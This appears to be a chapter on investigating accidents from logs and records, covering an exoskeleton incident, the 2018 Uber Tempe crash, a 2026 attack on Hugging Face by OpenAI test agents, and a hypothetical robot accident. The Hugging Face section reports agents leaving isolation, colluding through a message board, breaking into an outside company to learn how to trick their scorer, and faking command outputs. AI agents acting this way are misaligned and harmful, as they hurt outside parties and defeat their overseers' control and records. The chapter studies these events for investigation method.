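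The investigators found it harder to establish what happened in the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, so Paul might not have pushed Mike, but they had little confidence in this conclusion without the muscle-sensor readings.

The sampling rate is another reason for doubt. A shove might last 0.3 seconds, so a log with one reading a second has only a 30 per cent chance of recording it. Suppose the log shows no shove, and the investigator started out thinking that a push and an accidental fall were equally likely. If Paul pushed Mike, there is a 70 per cent chance that the log would miss the movement. If he didn't, the log would certainly show none. The probability of a push given the log is then 0.35/(0.35 + 0.5), or about 41 per cent, which is only a little below the initial 50 per cent.

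Ten readings a second would catch about three points during the same shove. If each reading stores all 12 values and the time in 56 bytes, even 100 readings a second would fill only about 160 MB in an eight-hour shift. Faster sampling would still not show whether Paul kept his elbows still and pushed Mike with his shoulder, because the log covers only the elbows.

The investigators recommended an alarm for failed muscle sensors, a fail-safe to keep the exoskeleton from freezing under load, a minimum distance for co-workers, and mandatory instructions to stop work. The alarm seems sensible, but a gap in a log does not show that a sensor has failed. The exoskeleton was otherwise working normally, so the fault may have affected only the recording.

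Afterwards, the investigators wished they had looked at the log before the interviews, because they could have asked better questions. They also saw a risk in doing so, because a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened. With two investigators, one could read the log while the other interviews the witnesses, and they could then compare their conclusions. The investigators found the muscle-sensor data hard to interpret and wanted a tool that could plot or replay them. ABOD3 already does this for R5 when it replays a stored trace beside a video.

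### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over. Police released a video from the car in which the woman appears out of the dark only moments before the impact. After watching it, Tempe's police chief said the crash would have been difficult to avoid.

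The software's records, however, showed that the sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the records in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
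|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
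| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path | Recognises the danger, but delays its response for a second |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and starts to slow down |
| 0.02 s | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The timeline shows why early detection didn't help. Whenever the software reclassified the object, it stopped using the earlier positions to predict where the object would go. It repeatedly started again as if the object were new, although a person walking at 1.4 metres a second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in two and a half seconds. The software also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

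Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay increased the impact speed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 43 miles an hour (19.2 m/s) and was about 22 metres away. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², its speed at impact would have been √(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 7.8 m/s (17 miles an hour), instead of 39 miles an hour. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. Braking 2.6 seconds before impact could have stopped the car.

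The log recorded what the radar and lidar (a laser scanner) detected and how the software responded, which a video from the road camera could not have revealed. Investigators needed other records to explain the operator's actions. She told them that she had been watching the self-driving system's display. The NTSB checked this against video from inside the car and phone records, and concluded that her own phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

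The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The agency also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators and Arizona's oversight of test cars. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. Winfield and colleagues cite a study that uses the term "moral crumple zones" for cases where human operators take the blame for errors they did not fully control. The Tempe timeline is useful here because it shows the operator's mistake separately from the design decisions that made her the last safeguard.

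### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The first step was to establish that the attack came from OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to examine unusual activity in its own systems. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account used by the agents. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI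 server. These matches between the two companies' separate records are much stronger evidence than both incidents happening in July.

OpenAI then invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

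They received 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files, and after joining these they had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average transcript had three million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, one person reading full time would need more than a century to finish them all.

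The investigators therefore used AI agents to search and classify the transcripts, and checked selected passages themselves. One of these AI agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. All of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out deliberate deception. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check on the classifications.

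#### Checking for missing records

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of these to agents in their transcripts. OpenAI traced six with a more thorough search. Most of the messages about the attack had therefore come from agents whose transcripts the investigators had not seen.

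Selecting transcripts by signs of a break-in also leaves out agents that read about the attack and ignored it, so nearly every agent seems to have joined. OpenAI later supplied a wider set of transcripts, from agents that had used the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and a bit over 90 per cent of the activity. The sample supports this, with some uncertainty. The transcripts covered 99 of 100 authors, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 95 to almost 100 per cent. They covered 93 of 100 actions, which gives an interval from about 86 to 97 per cent.

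Some of the records were false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had made a command appear to return something it had not. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could have missed better-hidden changes. OpenAI also did not copy the message board until 20 July, when agents already had enough access that they might have been able to edit it. The investigators thought this was unlikely to have affected their conclusions.

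#### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for steps where an agent had received the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. If it was 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 240, this method places step 210 at 14:02:30. It assumes that every step takes the same amount of time, so a single eight-minute calculation would make the estimates inaccurate.

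To test the method, they hid known times and tried to recover them. In about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur in clusters, which makes this test easier than the real task. The estimates are good enough to show how the attack grew from hour to hour, but not which of two agents acted first if they acted seconds apart.

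#### What the agents wanted

According to a summary of OpenAI's first account by The Decoder, a technology news site, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

They based this partly on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI classifier labelled the motives in each agent's written reasoning, and one agent could have several.

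| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures are too close to settle the question. When the classifier had to choose one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. But an agent might want records of earlier attempts to study the scorer, so the two categories overlap. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. The 100 agents joined the attack after others had started it, so their motives may differ from those of the first agents.

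The agents' situation is better evidence. Many were convinced that their tasks were impossible, and if they were right, there was no proper solution to steal. They already had a way to produce the answers the test asked for, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them, so information about the scorer would have been more useful to them than another copy of the answer. This argument does not depend entirely on the reasons they gave for joining, which may be incomplete.

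Hundreds of agents almost certainly cooperated in the attack. The scorer is the most likely main motive, but this is less certain, and the exact percentages could change if people checked the labels.

### From records to findings: an example with R5

The same procedure works for a small accident. Suppose R5 patrols a cold store, and at about 22:14 a worker trips over it in a dark aisle and breaks a wrist. R5 has a recorder with its own battery, which logs a heartbeat signal every second, even while the robot is in sleep mode.

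1. Preserve the evidence. Someone photographs R5 where it is and copies its memory card, the server's log, the plan and the security video. Nobody updates or restarts the robot first, and the investigators work only on copies.
2. Align the clocks. R5's headlight flashes appear in both the trace and the video. The camera's clock is 40.0 seconds ahead of the robot's at 20:00 and 40.6 seconds ahead at 22:00. At that rate of drift, it is about 40.7 seconds ahead at 22:14.
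3. Build one timeline from all the records, and mark the gaps. "No data from 22:07 to 22:08" is more accurate than leaving out that minute.
4. List the rival explanations, and work out what each would have left in the records before choosing between them.
5. State how confident each finding is, and what evidence could change it.

The table shows step 4 for this accident.

| Explanation | Expected records |
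|---|---|
| R5 was asleep | Sleep ran before the accident, the heartbeat continues, and there are no motor commands |
| R5 had stopped to protect its motors | The motor current passed its threshold, followed by a signal for help |
| R5 backed into the worker | Emergency Avoid and a command to reverse at the time of the fall |
| R5 had lost power | The heartbeat reports that the robot is off, or the recorder notes a loss of supply |

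The trace shows that Sleep ran at 22:05 and that the heartbeat continued. R5 sleeps only near an obstacle, and the trace confirms that there was one 20 cm away. The video shows a forklift taking away a pallet at 22:09, which left R5 asleep in an open aisle. R5 was not using its sensors, so the trace has no record of the pallet's removal. The trace is still needed to explain why R5 had stopped there, because the video doesn't show the reason.

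The investigators can be highly confident about the sleep and the pallet. They can be less sure that a light on the robot would have prevented the fall, since the worker may have been looking elsewhere. Testing the light with other workers in the same aisle would help. Meanwhile, R5's designer could keep a dim light on during sleep and have the robot check regularly whether the obstacle is still there.

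### Judging earlier decisions without hindsight

People who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate how obvious the warning signs were. On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

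To judge that decision fairly, an investigator has to know what else the staff were seeing. This alert may not have stood out if 300 similar ones a month turned out to be harmless, but the decision is harder to defend if it was the only one of its kind. The investigator can check by giving experienced people the alerts from that week, without telling them what happened later, and asking which tests they would have stopped.

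Hindsight can also lead to a recommendation that is too narrow. Anyone who reads the Tempe timeline knows that the "vehicle" was a woman with a bicycle, and so may recommend only better classification. There will always be objects that software can't classify, so it is more useful to ask how the car should respond when an unidentified object is moving towards its lane. That response would also protect someone pushing a pram or a wheelchair.

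### Who controls the evidence

Wijk and colleagues had to ask OpenAI for evidence, whereas the NTSB can subpoena it. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved in the attack. Their agreement covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

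The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the report. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's willingness to supply more data clearly improved the report, but another company could refuse, or stop after the first two days.

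The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. An independent investigator still needs to know that nobody has changed the log. A company could calculate a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and send it to an outside body without revealing the log's contents. After an accident, the investigator could recalculate the hash and compare it with the one the outside body received. This would expose later changes to the log, but not false entries that the agent wrote originally.

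### Private information in the evidence

A recorder raises the same privacy problems as a live feed, and it keeps the data for months. Designers can reduce these problems by storing distances instead of camera images where possible, and by deleting old video automatically. They should keep the record of decisions longer, because a family may not notice for weeks that a care robot has been failing to detect falls.

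In the Hugging Face case, agents had shared credentials and private data on the message board, so any copy of the evidence also contained the stolen material. Investigators should examine such evidence in a controlled place, and the owners should replace any exposed passwords before more people see the files. In their published findings, investigators can paraphrase private passages and state what kind of information they left out, so readers can judge whether the omission matters.
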